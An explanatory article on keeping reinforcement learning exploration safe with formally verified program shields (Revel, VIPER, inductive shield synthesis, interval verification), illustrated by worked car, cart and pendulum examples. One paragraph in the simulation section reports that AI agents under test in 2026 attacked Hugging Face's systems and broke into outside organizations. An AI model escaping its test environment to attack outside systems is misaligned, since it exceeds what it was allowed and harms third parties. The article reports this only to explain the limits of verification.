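# Keeping reinforcement learning exploration within verified safe programs throughout training

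## Background: learning by trial, safety requirements and policies written as programs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. The agent tries many actions before it is good at its task, and in a robot or a vehicle a bad action can damage property or injure someone. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the agent learn without causing such harm. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method for this problem called Revel. Every policy that the agent runs throughout training with Revel has a mathematical proof that it cannot enter a forbidden state, provided that the user has described the environment correctly.

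### States, actions, cost and policy

A car on a straight road has to reach an end point without exceeding a speed limit, as in "road", one of the ten test problems for Revel. The state is the situation at one moment, here the car's position and speed. The action is what the agent controls, here the acceleration. At each time step the agent applies an action and the environment moves to a new state, partly at random. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. Each step also has a cost c(s, a), for instance the distance still to go.

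A policy, π, is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Its quality is the total cost that it runs up on average,

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^i · c_i ],

where c_i is the cost at step i and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. To learn is to search for a policy with a low J. Many authors use rewards instead of costs and look for a high total.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A policy gradient method runs the network for a while, uses the recorded costs to estimate how J would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers J. Training usually adds exploration noise, a random amount on top of the network's output, because a network that always gave the same action in the same state would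 yield no information about the alternatives. If the noise makes the car accelerate a little harder and the costs fall, the next update shifts the network toward harder acceleration.

The noise can also push the car over the speed limit. Suppose the limit is 10 m/s, the time step is a tenth of a second and the car is travelling at 9.9 m/s. The network outputs an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², which would keep the car under the limit, but the noise adds 2 m/s² and the car ends the step at 10.15 m/s. Early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to their random starting values, it may do worse than this even without noise. Adding a speeding penalty to the cost helps only partly, because the penalty affects the gradient estimate only after the car has broken the limit.

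### What counts as safe exploration

Anderson and colleagues define safety using a set of unsafe states that the user designates. For the car, this set contains every state with a speed above 10 m/s. A policy π is safe, written Safe(π), if it cannot reach an unsafe state from any starting state in any number of steps. They determine which states are reachable using a worst-case model, P#, which gives for each state and action a set containing every possible next state.

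A learning process is then a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, π_m, with two requirements:

- π_m has the lowest J(π) of all policies π for which Safe(π) holds;
- Safe(π_i) holds for every i from 0 to m.

The definition requires the last policy to be the best safe one and every earlier policy to be safe too. Revel proves that every policy in the sequence is safe, but it does not guarantee that training reaches the best safe one. Because π₀ must also be safe, someone has to supply a safe policy before learning begins, even if it performs poorly.

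Requiring every policy in the sequence to be safe is stricter than the usual requirement. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes formal verification of learned policies as taking place after training and before deployment. Verification at that stage covers the final policy, π_m, but not the agent's behavior during training.

### Worst-case and probabilistic safety

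According to Anderson and colleagues, most researchers in safe reinforcement learning aim for safety with high probability or on average. Constrained policy optimization, one of the methods they compared with Revel, takes this approach. It treats safety violations as an additional cost and is designed to keep that cost below a set threshold.

If a safety requirement allows a small chance of violation in each episode, the chance of at least one violation grows as training continues. Training on the road task took 100,000 time steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so it ran for at least 1,000 episodes. A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of speeding in each episode would meet many probabilistic requirements, but over 1,000 independent episodes it has a 63% chance of speeding at least once.

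Under worst-case safety, a policy is unsafe if the worst-case model permits even one run that enters an unsafe state, however unlikely that run is. This suits settings in which a single violation is unacceptable, but the car must allow for combinations of slope, wind and engine response that almost never occur together. It may therefore have to keep further below the limit than a driver would think necessary. The guarantee also depends entirely on the model. If the real car can accelerate harder than P# allows, the proof does not apply to it. Anderson and colleagues themselves warn that safety specifications are hard to write and that inexpert users "may feel an unwarranted sense of security".

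### Policies written as programs

A policy can be a short program instead of a neural network. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) worked with programs that combine constants, arithmetic, if-then-else tests and standard controllers from a library. One program their method found controls the accelerator in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Its single test is whether the car is within 0.011 of the track's centre line (in the simulator's units). If it is, a feedback controller drives the engine speed towards 0.45, and otherwise towards 0.39. The program reads two of the car's 29 sensors.

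Revel uses such a program as a shield, g, meaning a verified symbolic program that acts whenever the network's action cannot be shown safe. Its shields divide the states into a few regions with linear inequalities and give the action in each region by a linear formula. A shield for the car might look like this, with the speed v in m/s and the acceleration a in m/s²:

```
if v ≤ 8 then a = 3
else          a = 2 × (9.5 − v)
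```

This program is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose each step changes the speed from v to v + 0.1a, plus or minus a disturbance of at most 0.05 m/s. In the first branch, the new speed is at most 8 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 8.35 m/s. In the second, it is at most 0.8v + 1.9 + 0.05, which is greatest at v = 10, where it equals 9.95 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s or less will therefore still be within that limit after one step, and so after every later step.

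The states with speeds up to 10 m/s form an invariant, φ, which is a set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe state, and that the car cannot leave while the proven policy acts. Finding an invariant for a policy proves the policy safe. A car requires some argument of this kind because its speed can take infinitely many values, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) points out that exhaustive checking is infeasible for systems with infinitely many states. A verifier is a tool that finds such proofs automatically.

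A safety proof does not show that the car will ever arrive, since a car that never moves is safe. The proofs in Revel's experiments also cover only a fixed number of steps, T. They show that the policy cannot violate the safety property within T steps of any state in φ.

The hand proof took two short calculations because the program has two branches. Neural networks have far more. In the common ReLU design, each unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise, so every unit is a branch, and 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations. Many of these can never occur, but the verifier has to establish which. Each further time step adds another copy of the network to the calculation.

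However, programs are harder to train. Policy gradient methods need a policy whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the output of a program with if-then tests may not. Verma and colleagues add that direct search over programs often fails to meet basic performance objectives. Revel therefore trains a network but proves safety for a program.

### Verifying neural networks since 2020

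Anderson and colleagues rejected the more obvious design, which verifies the network itself instead of a program each time the network changes, as computationally infeasible. They reported in 2020 that state-of-the-art techniques could not verify a single network from their benchmarks within half an hour. Even if each proof had taken only half an hour, one proof per episode over 1,000 episodes would have taken 500 hours.

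Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and the clearest record is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest results. The best tools use graphics processors to compute upper and lower bounds on a network's output for a whole set of inputs at once. Where the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem, for example by fixing one unit as on or off, and repeats the process on each part. One long-standing set of problems, ACAS Xu, concerns 45 networks of 300 units each that advise aircraft on turns to prevent collisions. The original verification times ran from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 properties and finding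 counterexamples to the other 47.

A newer benchmark, cersyve, is closer to what Revel has to verify. Each network in it contains the controller, the dynamics of the system and a learned safety certificate. The verifier must decide whether the certificate holds over the whole bounded state space, including whether the system stays inside the certified set. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. But these networks are small, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. On a set of image classifiers chosen for difficulty, the best tool settled 63.3% of the instances, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, another strong entrant, gave 94.

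Most of the competition's problems concern a network in isolation (open-loop verification). Driving is a closed loop, in which each action changes the state that the network receives next. Small errors can add up, so a policy that is robust at every step can still violate safety over a long run, as the *Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* explains. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied the splitting technique to closed loops with a tool named CLIPPER. It certified a network for adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a safe distance, over 50 time steps in half a second. Four other tools took between 10 and 111 seconds, and a fifth reached no conclusion. CLIPPER certified six of the eight test problems whose safety requirement holds, taking a little over 14 minutes on the slowest. No tool in the comparison could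 certify the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft, and Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle".

Revel's benchmarks also include a cruise-control task, but the networks and dynamics differ, so these results don't repeat the 2020 test. They do make the half-hour figure a poor guide to how long it takes to verify a small controller today. Checking after every update might now be practical for the easiest tasks, though probably not for a system like the quadrotor. Even with a fast verifier, a half-trained network is often actually unsafe. The verifier would then return a counterexample, and the agent would still need a safe action to take.

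### The training loop and what runs in it

Revel begins with a handmade shield, g, and an invariant, φ, that proves it safe. The first operation, lift, adds a neural network, f, that imitates the shield, forming a neurosymbolic policy (g, φ, f). The second, update, improves f by policy gradients and leaves g and φ unchanged. The third, projection, searches for a new verified program that best imitates the trained policy, together with a new invariant. That program becomes the shield for the next loop. Anderson and colleagues produced five new shields in each training run, at even intervals. The alternation between updates and projection comes from Verma and colleagues, who used it without any safety requirement. Their mixed policy added the network's output to the program's, whereas Revel switches between the two.

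The policy that runs during training is therefore a mixed program that contains a neural network. Before each action, a monitor checks whether every state that could follow the network's proposed action lies in the invariant. If so, the program takes that action, and if not, the shield acts instead. In the earlier example of the car at 9.9 m/s, suppose the network proposes an acceleration of 2.5 m/s². With the disturbance, the next speed could be as high as 10.2 m/s, so the shield brakes at 0.8 m/s². At 6 m/s, the monitor would allow the same proposal.

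The network has no safety proof and might well break the limit on its own. The purely symbolic program is its fallback and the basis of the proof. From any state in φ, this shield keeps the car in φ, so a safe action is always available when the monitor rejects the network's. The proof doesn't depend on the contents of f, so the network can change thousands of times between projections without a new proof.

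## Deciding whether training itself must be safe or only the final policy

To run a verified shield behind the network throughout training, someone has to write a worst-case model and a first safe program before learning starts. The monitor then has to check every action, and the agent can never try an action that the proof does not cover. A simpler plan is to train the network without restrictions and verify only the finished policy, π_m, before anyone relies on it.

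Verifying safety throughout training and verifying only the final policy both require a model of the environment, because a policy's safety depends on how its actions change the state. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a controller for the Atari game Pong but could not prove that it never loses, because they had no equations for the game's dynamics. They could only compute, at five sampled states, how far the inputs could change before the controller's action changed. Verifying only the final policy therefore postpones the modelling but still requires it. Safe exploration also needs a safe program to start from.

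### Distilling the network into a decision tree

VIPER, the method that Bastani and his co-authors introduced, replaces the trained network with a decision tree, a program of nested tests that each compare one state variable with a threshold. The tree goes into service and the network serves only as its teacher. The steps are:

1. Train a neural network by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Run the network, record the states it visits and its action in each, and fit a decision tree to these records.
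3. Run the tree, record the states that it visits, and label each one with the action that the network would have taken there.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones, fit a new tree, and go back to step 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Keep the tree that performs best and verify it.

Step 3 is necessary because the tree's choices differ slightly from the network's, so it drifts into states that the network never visited. An older algorithm, DAGGER, already worked this way. VIPER adds a weight to each state s,

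V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward that the network collects from s onwards and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a. The weight is large where one wrong action ruins the rest of the run and small where any action will do. On Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The smaller tree was also about twelve times faster to check.

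Bastani and colleagues did have equations for a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a screen and the policy moves a paddle along the bottom edge. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. Both the tree and the ball's motion are piecewise linear, so the states divide into regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. The researchers wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, and they could write this claim as a formula made of linear inequalities. They gave its negation to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy such formulas.

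Z3 found a counterexample in which a ball that starts near the side of the screen gets past the paddle because the paddle keeps moving back and forth. Adding a test at the top of the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. In each case, Z3 then proved in under five seconds that no other counterexample exists. The original network did not lose from that position, but nobody could tell whether it lost from others.

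The proof for a second task, cart-pole, was much weaker. In this task, a cart moves along a track while keeping a pole upright. A tree with three nodes achieved a full score. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps. The proof also uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly vertical.

Distillation can also lose performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree policy performs poorly when it cannot approximate the teacher well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, and they gave no safety proof for that tree.

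### Keeping the network and adding a shield afterwards

The loss of performance that *Iterative Bounding MDPs* describes matters less if the network stays in use and the simpler program intervenes only to keep the system safe. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that a program that only has to keep a system safe can be far simpler than one that has to perform well. Their procedure starts with a trained network and a template for the program. In their experiments, the template was a linear formula with unknown coefficients.

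1. Search for the coefficients. The algorithm shifts them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs both candidate programs in simulation, and moves towards the one whose actions are closer to the network's. A candidate that enters an unsafe state incurs a large penalty.
2. Search for an invariant that proves the program safe.
3. If the search fails, halve the region of starting states under consideration and return to step 1.
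4. If it succeeds, store the program with its invariant and look for a starting state that no stored invariant covers. This state is the counterexample that guides the next round, which begins again at step 1.

The procedure ends when the invariants together cover every starting state. Each invariant takes the form E(s) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial in the state variables that meets three conditions:

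- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s;
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program can move the system from s to s′.

A run where E starts at or below zero then keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The third condition is stricter than the definition of an invariant requires, but it lets a fast convex solver find the coefficients of E.

One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, a system with a position x and a velocity y that the controller must bring to rest. The first round produced the program 0.39x − 1.41y, whose invariant did not cover the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. A second round, for the region near that state, produced 0.88x − 2.34y. The two invariants together covered all the starting states, and the finished program applies a formula whose invariant contains the current state.

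When the system is in use, the program guards the network through a monitor, as in Revel. But Revel's shield operates from the first training step, whereas Zhu and colleagues build theirs from an already trained network.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control problems with between 2 and 18 state variables, running 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for each. The trained networks violated the safety requirement in eight of the problems, and the shields prevented every violation. Building a shield took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. The table gives some of their results.

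| Problem | State variables | Violations by the network alone | Shield interventions in 5 million steps | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.03% |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

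The extra running time stayed below 10% in every problem except the last, where the network kept steering back towards the limit and about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary. In the eight-car platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so the shield had to act several times in a row. The network was still worth keeping because, with its shield, it brought the self-driving car to a steady state in 146 steps on average, compared with 514 for the program alone.

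The method depends on the user's choice of polynomial. With degree 2, the search found no invariant for the pendulum within two hours, but with degree 4, verification took 23 seconds. Degree 8 was too slow for the eight-car platoon. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may never terminate and that a failed search does not show a program is unsafe.

Neither method protects anything while the network is learning, because both start from a network trained without a shield. Both then run more unverified policies. VIPER runs its trees to collect data, and the search for a shield runs candidate programs and penalizes the ones that fail, though on a real machine these failures would be accidents.

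### Verifying while the network trains

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) ran the verifier during training. They wanted a neural controller that provably stays safe for the first K steps from every state in a given starting region. Their model of the environment is a ReLU network, so the controller and the model, repeated once for each time step, form one large network that an ordinary neural network verifier, in this case α,β-CROWN, can analyse.

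Training begins with a short horizon of k steps and lengthens it in phases. In each phase, the algorithm divides the starting region into cells, and the verifier computes bounds on the states that the controller could reach from each cell. If the bounds extend into the unsafe states, the training loss gains a penalty:

loss = ordinary safe-learning loss + λ × bound loss.

The bounds change gradually with the controller's parameters, so gradient descent can tighten them until they fit inside the safe region. The algorithm also stores the cells that came close to a violation and keeps training on them, which makes later phases less likely to undo the progress of earlier ones. A phase ends when every cell passes or after a maximum number of rounds.

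Longer horizons make the combined network deeper and the bounds slower to compute. Wu and colleagues therefore split the horizon into intervals and use the bounds at the end of one interval as the starting set for the next. For a lane-following car, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training on a single cell at a 20-step horizon from 186 seconds to 25.

A single controller did not always pass in every starting cell. In a three-dimensional drone task, it passed in only 74.7% of them. The algorithm then grouped the remaining cells by the kind of violation and trained more controllers for each group until every cell had a controller with a proof. At the start of a run, the system looks up the controller for the current state.

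The final proofs covered between 15 and 80 steps of each 500-step episode, depending on the task. For lane following, they covered 80 steps, compared with at most 8 for five other safe-learning methods. The evidence for the remaining 420 steps is that ten million sampled starting states produced no violation. Safety substantially reduced performance on this task, with an average reward of 214 compared with 383 for the best of the other methods. On a task with moving obstacles, however, the verified controllers had the highest reward.

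This method verifies controllers during training but does not make exploration safe. The verifier's result only adds a penalty to the loss, so an unverified controller can still act. Training continues while some cells still fail, and even a controller that passes for 10 steps has no proof for the other 490. Training also starts from a controller that an ordinary safe-learning method produced without proving it safe. For lane following, Wu and colleagues added a large penalty for unsafe states, but the controller can learn from that penalty only by entering those states. They prove a limited form of safety for π_m, the last policy in the sequence π₀, …, π_m, and leave the earlier policies unproven.

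*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) follows a similar design. It penalizes growth in the set of reachable states while a network learns, and it gradually lengthens the horizon from a single step. This makes the trained controller easier to certify, but the penalty again does not prevent the controller from taking unsafe actions during training.

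### What verification after training can prove in 2026

The most mature verification tools check one decision at a time. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, such a tool might prove that a robot never chooses to drive forward when an obstacle is straight ahead, whatever the noise in its sensors. Proofs about whole runs have no standard benchmarks yet and, unlike proofs about single decisions, they need a model of the environment.

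Some newer methods map the states in which a policy fails, instead of only reporting whether it is safe. On a collision-avoidance task called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region. A probabilistic method covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Such a map can direct further training or show where a shield has to act. But the probabilistic map cannot prove that a policy is safe, because it misses nearly a tenth of the unsafe region.

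The survey describes shields as demonstrated mainly in small problems with discrete states. That description is too narrow for the work covered here, since Zhu and colleagues' 15 problems all have continuous states and actions. The survey's broader criticism, that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, applies to all three methods above.

### The decision rule

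If an unsafe state during training can do real harm, every policy that runs during training has to be safe. Otherwise, certifying the final policy is enough.

When an agent trains in a simulator, its crashes do no harm and use only computing time. Requiring safety there would prevent no accidents, but it would restrict the agent's experience and require someone to write a safe program in advance. Unrestricted training also lets the developer use any learning algorithm. The remaining risk is that the final policy fails verification and the developer has to repair or retrain it, as happened on a small scale with the Pong paddle.

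When a policy is trained on a physical machine or a live system, a proof that covers only the final policy comes too late to prevent harm during training. Zhu and colleagues studied, among other problems, the cooling of server racks and the control of blood glucose in diabetic patients, where the level must stay above a threshold. A network that learned either task by trial on a working data centre or a real patient could do damage in the first hour. Choosing a learning method that discourages violations is not enough either, since Anderson and colleagues found that constrained policy optimization failed to keep exploration safe in many of their tests.

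Many projects fall under both parts of the rule. For example, a developer might train a robot in simulation and then let it keep learning in a factory. Training in simulation requires only a certificate for the final policy, while learning in the factory must be safe at every step. The simulation stage can also produce a synthesized program and invariant that together form a shield. Safe exploration in the factory can start from this shield if its proof holds for a worst-case model of the real robot.

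### Does simulation remove the problem?

When training in a simulator is harmless, a policy can be trained there without safe exploration, then verified and deployed. This is sound if the policy never changes after deployment and the model covers everything the real system can do, but both conditions are hard to meet.

For the car with a limit of 10 m/s and time steps of 0.1 seconds, the policy a = 5 × (10 − v) changes the speed from v to 0.5v + 5 in each step of a simulator without disturbances. The speed never exceeds 10 m/s if it starts at or below 10 m/s, so the policy is provably safe in that simulator. On a real road, wind or a slope can add 0.05 m/s in one step, which would take a car travelling at 10 m/s to 10.05 m/s. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes there are no disturbances.

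Zhu and colleagues tested a gap of this kind by lengthening the pole in cart-pole by 0.15 metres after training. They had enlarged the network and trained it to be nearly optimal for the original pole, but it failed 3 times in 1,000 runs with the longer one. A new shield for the longer pole prevented the failures with 8 interventions. Building the shield took 239 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500. The researchers could put the new length into the equations, but this remedy works only if someone knows that the pole has changed and by how much.

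A proof can allow for limited differences between the simulator and the real system. Zhu and colleagues do this by adding a bounded disturbance to their equations, and Revel does it with a worst-case model. Both guarantees fail if the real system goes outside the bounds, so the gap between simulator and world is no reason by itself to prefer one to the other. The gap matters to the choice because a policy trained in simulation may perform badly on the real machine, and an obvious remedy is to let it keep learning there. Each update then produces a policy that the old certificate does not cover, and accidents during training can do real damage.

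A simulator must also be closed off from the world, and some of the tests that AI developers ran in 2026 were not. OpenAI concluded in an August 2026 technical report that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into outside organizations. A certificate issued before release would have come too late in these cases. The safe exploration described here was not available either, because nobody can write the worst-case model, P#, for such agents. They act by running commands and sending messages, and the state includes the software on every computer they can reach. P# would have to give a set containing every possible result of every command. Without knowledge of those computers, the only set certain to be large enough would include unsafe states, so the monitor would reject every action.

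## Writing the worst-case model and the first safe program

Cars and pendulums follow known equations, so an engineer can write a worst-case model for them. Revel needs five inputs before training begins:

- the set of unsafe states;
- the set of possible starting states, S₀;
- the worst-case model, P#;
- a first shield, g₀;
- an invariant, φ₀, that proves g₀ safe.

A cart with a single state variable, its speed v in m/s, is enough to show all five. Each time step lasts a tenth of a second and changes the speed according to

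v′ = v + 0.1a + e,

where a is the acceleration that the agent chooses and e is a disturbance between −0.01 and 0.01. Every speed above 1 is unsafe, and the cart starts at rest. The first shield is g₀(v) = 0.5 − v, which speeds the cart up when it is slower than 0.5 m/s and brakes when it is faster. Putting this formula in place of a gives v′ = 0.9v + 0.05 + e. From speeds between 0 and 1, the lowest possible next speed is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 and the highest is 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96. The shield therefore maps the interval [0, 1] into [0.04, 0.96], and φ₀ = [0, 1] is an invariant.

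### What the worst-case model must contain

P#(s, a) must contain every next state that has a probability above zero in the real environment, and S₀ must contain every state in which a run can begin. For the cart, P#(v, a) is the interval from v + 0.1a − 0.01 to v + 0.1a + 0.01. At 0.6 m/s with an acceleration of 0.3 m/s², it is [0.62, 0.64].

Anderson explains in his doctoral dissertation, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (2023), that P# and S₀ discard probabilities and keep only what can happen. Disturbances must therefore be bounded. In Revel's cruise-control task, the lead car's acceleration follows a truncated normal distribution. Without the truncation, every acceleration would be possible, so P# would have to include a lead car that stops instantly, and no program could pass verification.

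P# may also contain next states that can never occur. A proof that uses it is still valid but harder to find. Suppose the builder of the cart is unsure about the floor and widens the disturbance to ±0.05. The shield then maps [0, 1] into exactly [0, 1], so the proof still succeeds. At ±0.06 the result is [−0.01, 1.01] and the proof fails. The builder can then measure the floor more carefully or write a shield that corrects more strongly. The program 1 − 2v maps [0, 1] into [0.04, 0.96] even at ±0.06.

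### Bounding a sine with straight lines

Anderson and colleagues built P# by hand for each of their ten test problems, starting from the physics. Their verifier needs piecewise linear models, but the equations for some problems contain sines and cosines. They replaced each of these functions with piecewise linear upper and lower bounds, and P# contains every value between them.

A pendulum shows how this works. Gravity changes its angular velocity in each step by an amount proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. Between 0 and 90 degrees (π/2 radians), the sine curve lies below the line θ and above the straight line that joins its two ends:

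2θ/π ≤ sin θ ≤ θ.

At 90 degrees the lower line is at 1 and the upper line at 1.57. For a pendulum one metre long and a time step of 0.05 seconds, the change in angular velocity is about 0.49 × sin θ, so this gap adds 0.28 radians per second of uncertainty to a single step. Splitting the range at 45 degrees gives much tighter bounds:

- from 0 to π/4, 0.900θ ≤ sin θ ≤ θ;
- from π/4 to π/2, 0.414 + 0.372θ ≤ sin θ ≤ 0.474 + 0.383θ.

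The gap is now below 0.08 everywhere, and the uncertainty in one step is below 0.04 radians per second. More pieces would reduce both further, but each one adds a case for the verifier to check. Whoever writes the model also has to round the coefficients so that the lower lines move down and the upper lines move up, or the true sine will fall slightly outside the bounds at some angle.

Zhu and colleagues instead replaced such functions with Taylor expansions, polynomials that match a function closely near one point. They also used Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each time step. Both give approximations rather than bounds. For example, the polynomial θ − θ³/6 approximates sin θ but gives 0.925 at 90 degrees, where the sine is 1. A model built this way contains the real behaviour only if its disturbance term is large enough to cover both errors.

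One reviewer of Anderson and colleagues' paper called it "very unrealistic" to assume that P# is available for real-world problems, and others asked where P# and the first safe shield come from. The dissertation answers the question about P# for robots, where engineers can often write an approximate model before they collect any data. But precise physical models are expensive to develop and often intractable to verify, according to an EasyChair abstract for a talk on joint work with Nathan Fulton. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, add that piecewise linear bounds are difficult to produce for a model that keeps changing, as it does when the agent learns the dynamics from data.

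### The three conditions on an invariant

Written out in terms of P#, the definition of an invariant φ for a shield g has three conditions:

1. φ contains every state in S₀.
2. For every state s in φ, all of P#(s, g(s)) lies in φ.
3. φ contains no unsafe state.

In Revel, the second condition applies only to the shield, because the monitor checks the network's actions separately.

The second condition usually makes φ smaller than the set of states that are not unsafe. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a controller that must keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum starts within 20 degrees of the vertical, with an angular velocity of at most 20 degrees per second. A state is unsafe if the angle reaches 90 degrees or the angular velocity reaches 90 degrees per second. A pendulum at 89 degrees that is falling at 89 degrees per second is not yet unsafe, but it will be about a hundredth of a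 second later. For the program −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity, they found an invariant that covers a much smaller region than the safety requirement permits. They presume that the states outside the invariant can lead to a fall.

One shield can have several invariants. Starting from rest, the cart under g₀ can never go faster than 0.6 m/s, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.6, so the interval [0, 0.6] is also an invariant. Both intervals prove the program safe, but [0, 1] is the better choice because it lets the network use the whole permitted speed range during training, while [0, 0.6] would limit it to 0.6 m/s.

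The main concern in writing g₀ is how it behaves at the edges of φ. At 1 m/s, the cart's shield commands −0.5 m/s², which slows the cart by 0.05 m/s in one step, five times the largest disturbance. At rest, it speeds the cart up by the same amount. Any formula works if its correction at the edges exceeds the worst disturbance without overshooting the opposite edge. The program doesn't have to perform well. This one settles between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s when the limit is 1 m/s, and improving on that is left to the network. With more state variables, the coefficients are harder to guess, and Zhu and colleagues found those of the pendulum program by random search.

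### Proving a program safe with intervals

The cart's invariant took one line of algebra. For longer programs Revel uses abstract interpretation, a way to prove properties of a program by computing with sets that contain all its possible states. The simplest such set is an interval, or, with several state variables, a box that gives each variable its own lower and upper bound. The verifier runs the program on the whole box at once, using rules such as these:

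- [p, q] + [r, s] = [p + r, q + s];
- c − [p, q] = [c − q, c − p].

Applied step by step to the cart with v in [0, 1], the rules give the following results:

1. The shield's output, 0.5 − v, lies in [−0.5, 0.5].
2. The change in speed, 0.1a, lies in [−0.05, 0.05].
3. The sum v + 0.1a lies in [−0.05, 1.05].
4. With the disturbance, the next speed lies in [−0.06, 1.06].

This interval extends beyond [0, 1], so the verifier rejects a program that is safe. The problem is in line 3, which combines the highest speed, 1, with the strongest acceleration, 0.5, although the shield accelerates that hard only when the cart is standing still. Line 3 allows this combination because intervals record the range of each quantity but not how speed and acceleration are related.

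Splitting the interval restores enough of that connection. The same rules applied to each quarter of [0, 1] give these results:

| Speed now | Shield's acceleration | Next speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.015 to 0.31 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.535 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.25 to 0 | 0.465 to 0.76 |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.5 to −0.25 | 0.69 to 0.985 |

Every result now lies inside [0, 1], so the verifier accepts the program, even though the bounds are still looser than the true range of 0.04 to 0.96.

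The opposite mistake, accepting an unsafe program, cannot happen as long as P# is correct and the verifier has no bugs. Each rule produces an interval that contains every value the exact calculation could produce, so any reachable unsafe state lies in the computed set and the verifier detects the overlap. For example, the program 1.2 − v steers towards a speed above the limit. At 1 m/s it still accelerates, and the next speed can be 1.03. However finely the verifier splits the interval, one of the pieces contains 1 and its result contains 1.03. A rejection, however, can mean either that the program is unsafe or that the bounds are too loose.

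Boxes cause more trouble when safety depends on two variables together. Suppose a car must stop before a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres to stop. A box that allows every distance from 0 to 100 metres and every speed from 0 to 10 m/s includes a car one metre from the wall at 10 m/s, which no program can stop in time. The invariant must therefore set a lower speed limit at shorter distances. A verifier can build such a set from many small boxes or, as Zhu and colleagues did, describe it with a polynomial in both variables.

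### Proofs that stop after T steps

Anderson's dissertation describes another way to use the same arithmetic, which is to start from S₀ and compute an interval for the speed after each step in turn. The looseness of the intervals accumulates. For the cart, starting from rest and without splitting, the width of the interval grows by 10% at each step, plus 0.02 for the disturbance. The upper bound on the speed is 0.94 m/s after 19 steps and 1.01 m/s after 20, when the verifier reports a possible violation, although the true speed never exceeds 0.6 m/s.

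Proving safety for a limited number of steps is therefore easier than proving it for all time. Anderson and colleagues define safety for all time in their main text, but an appendix limits the proofs in their experiments to T steps from any state in φ. This weaker guarantee does not require φ to be closed under the shield's actions, so the shield may take the system out of φ as long as the system reaches no unsafe state within T steps.

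The unsafe program 1.2 − v passes this weaker test. Let φ be [0, 0.5]. From any speed in that interval, the highest possible speed after n steps is 1.3 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ:

| Steps | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.02 |

The proof is valid with T = 9. But if this program stays in control long enough, the cart will break the limit, because the program pushes its speed towards 1.2 m/s.

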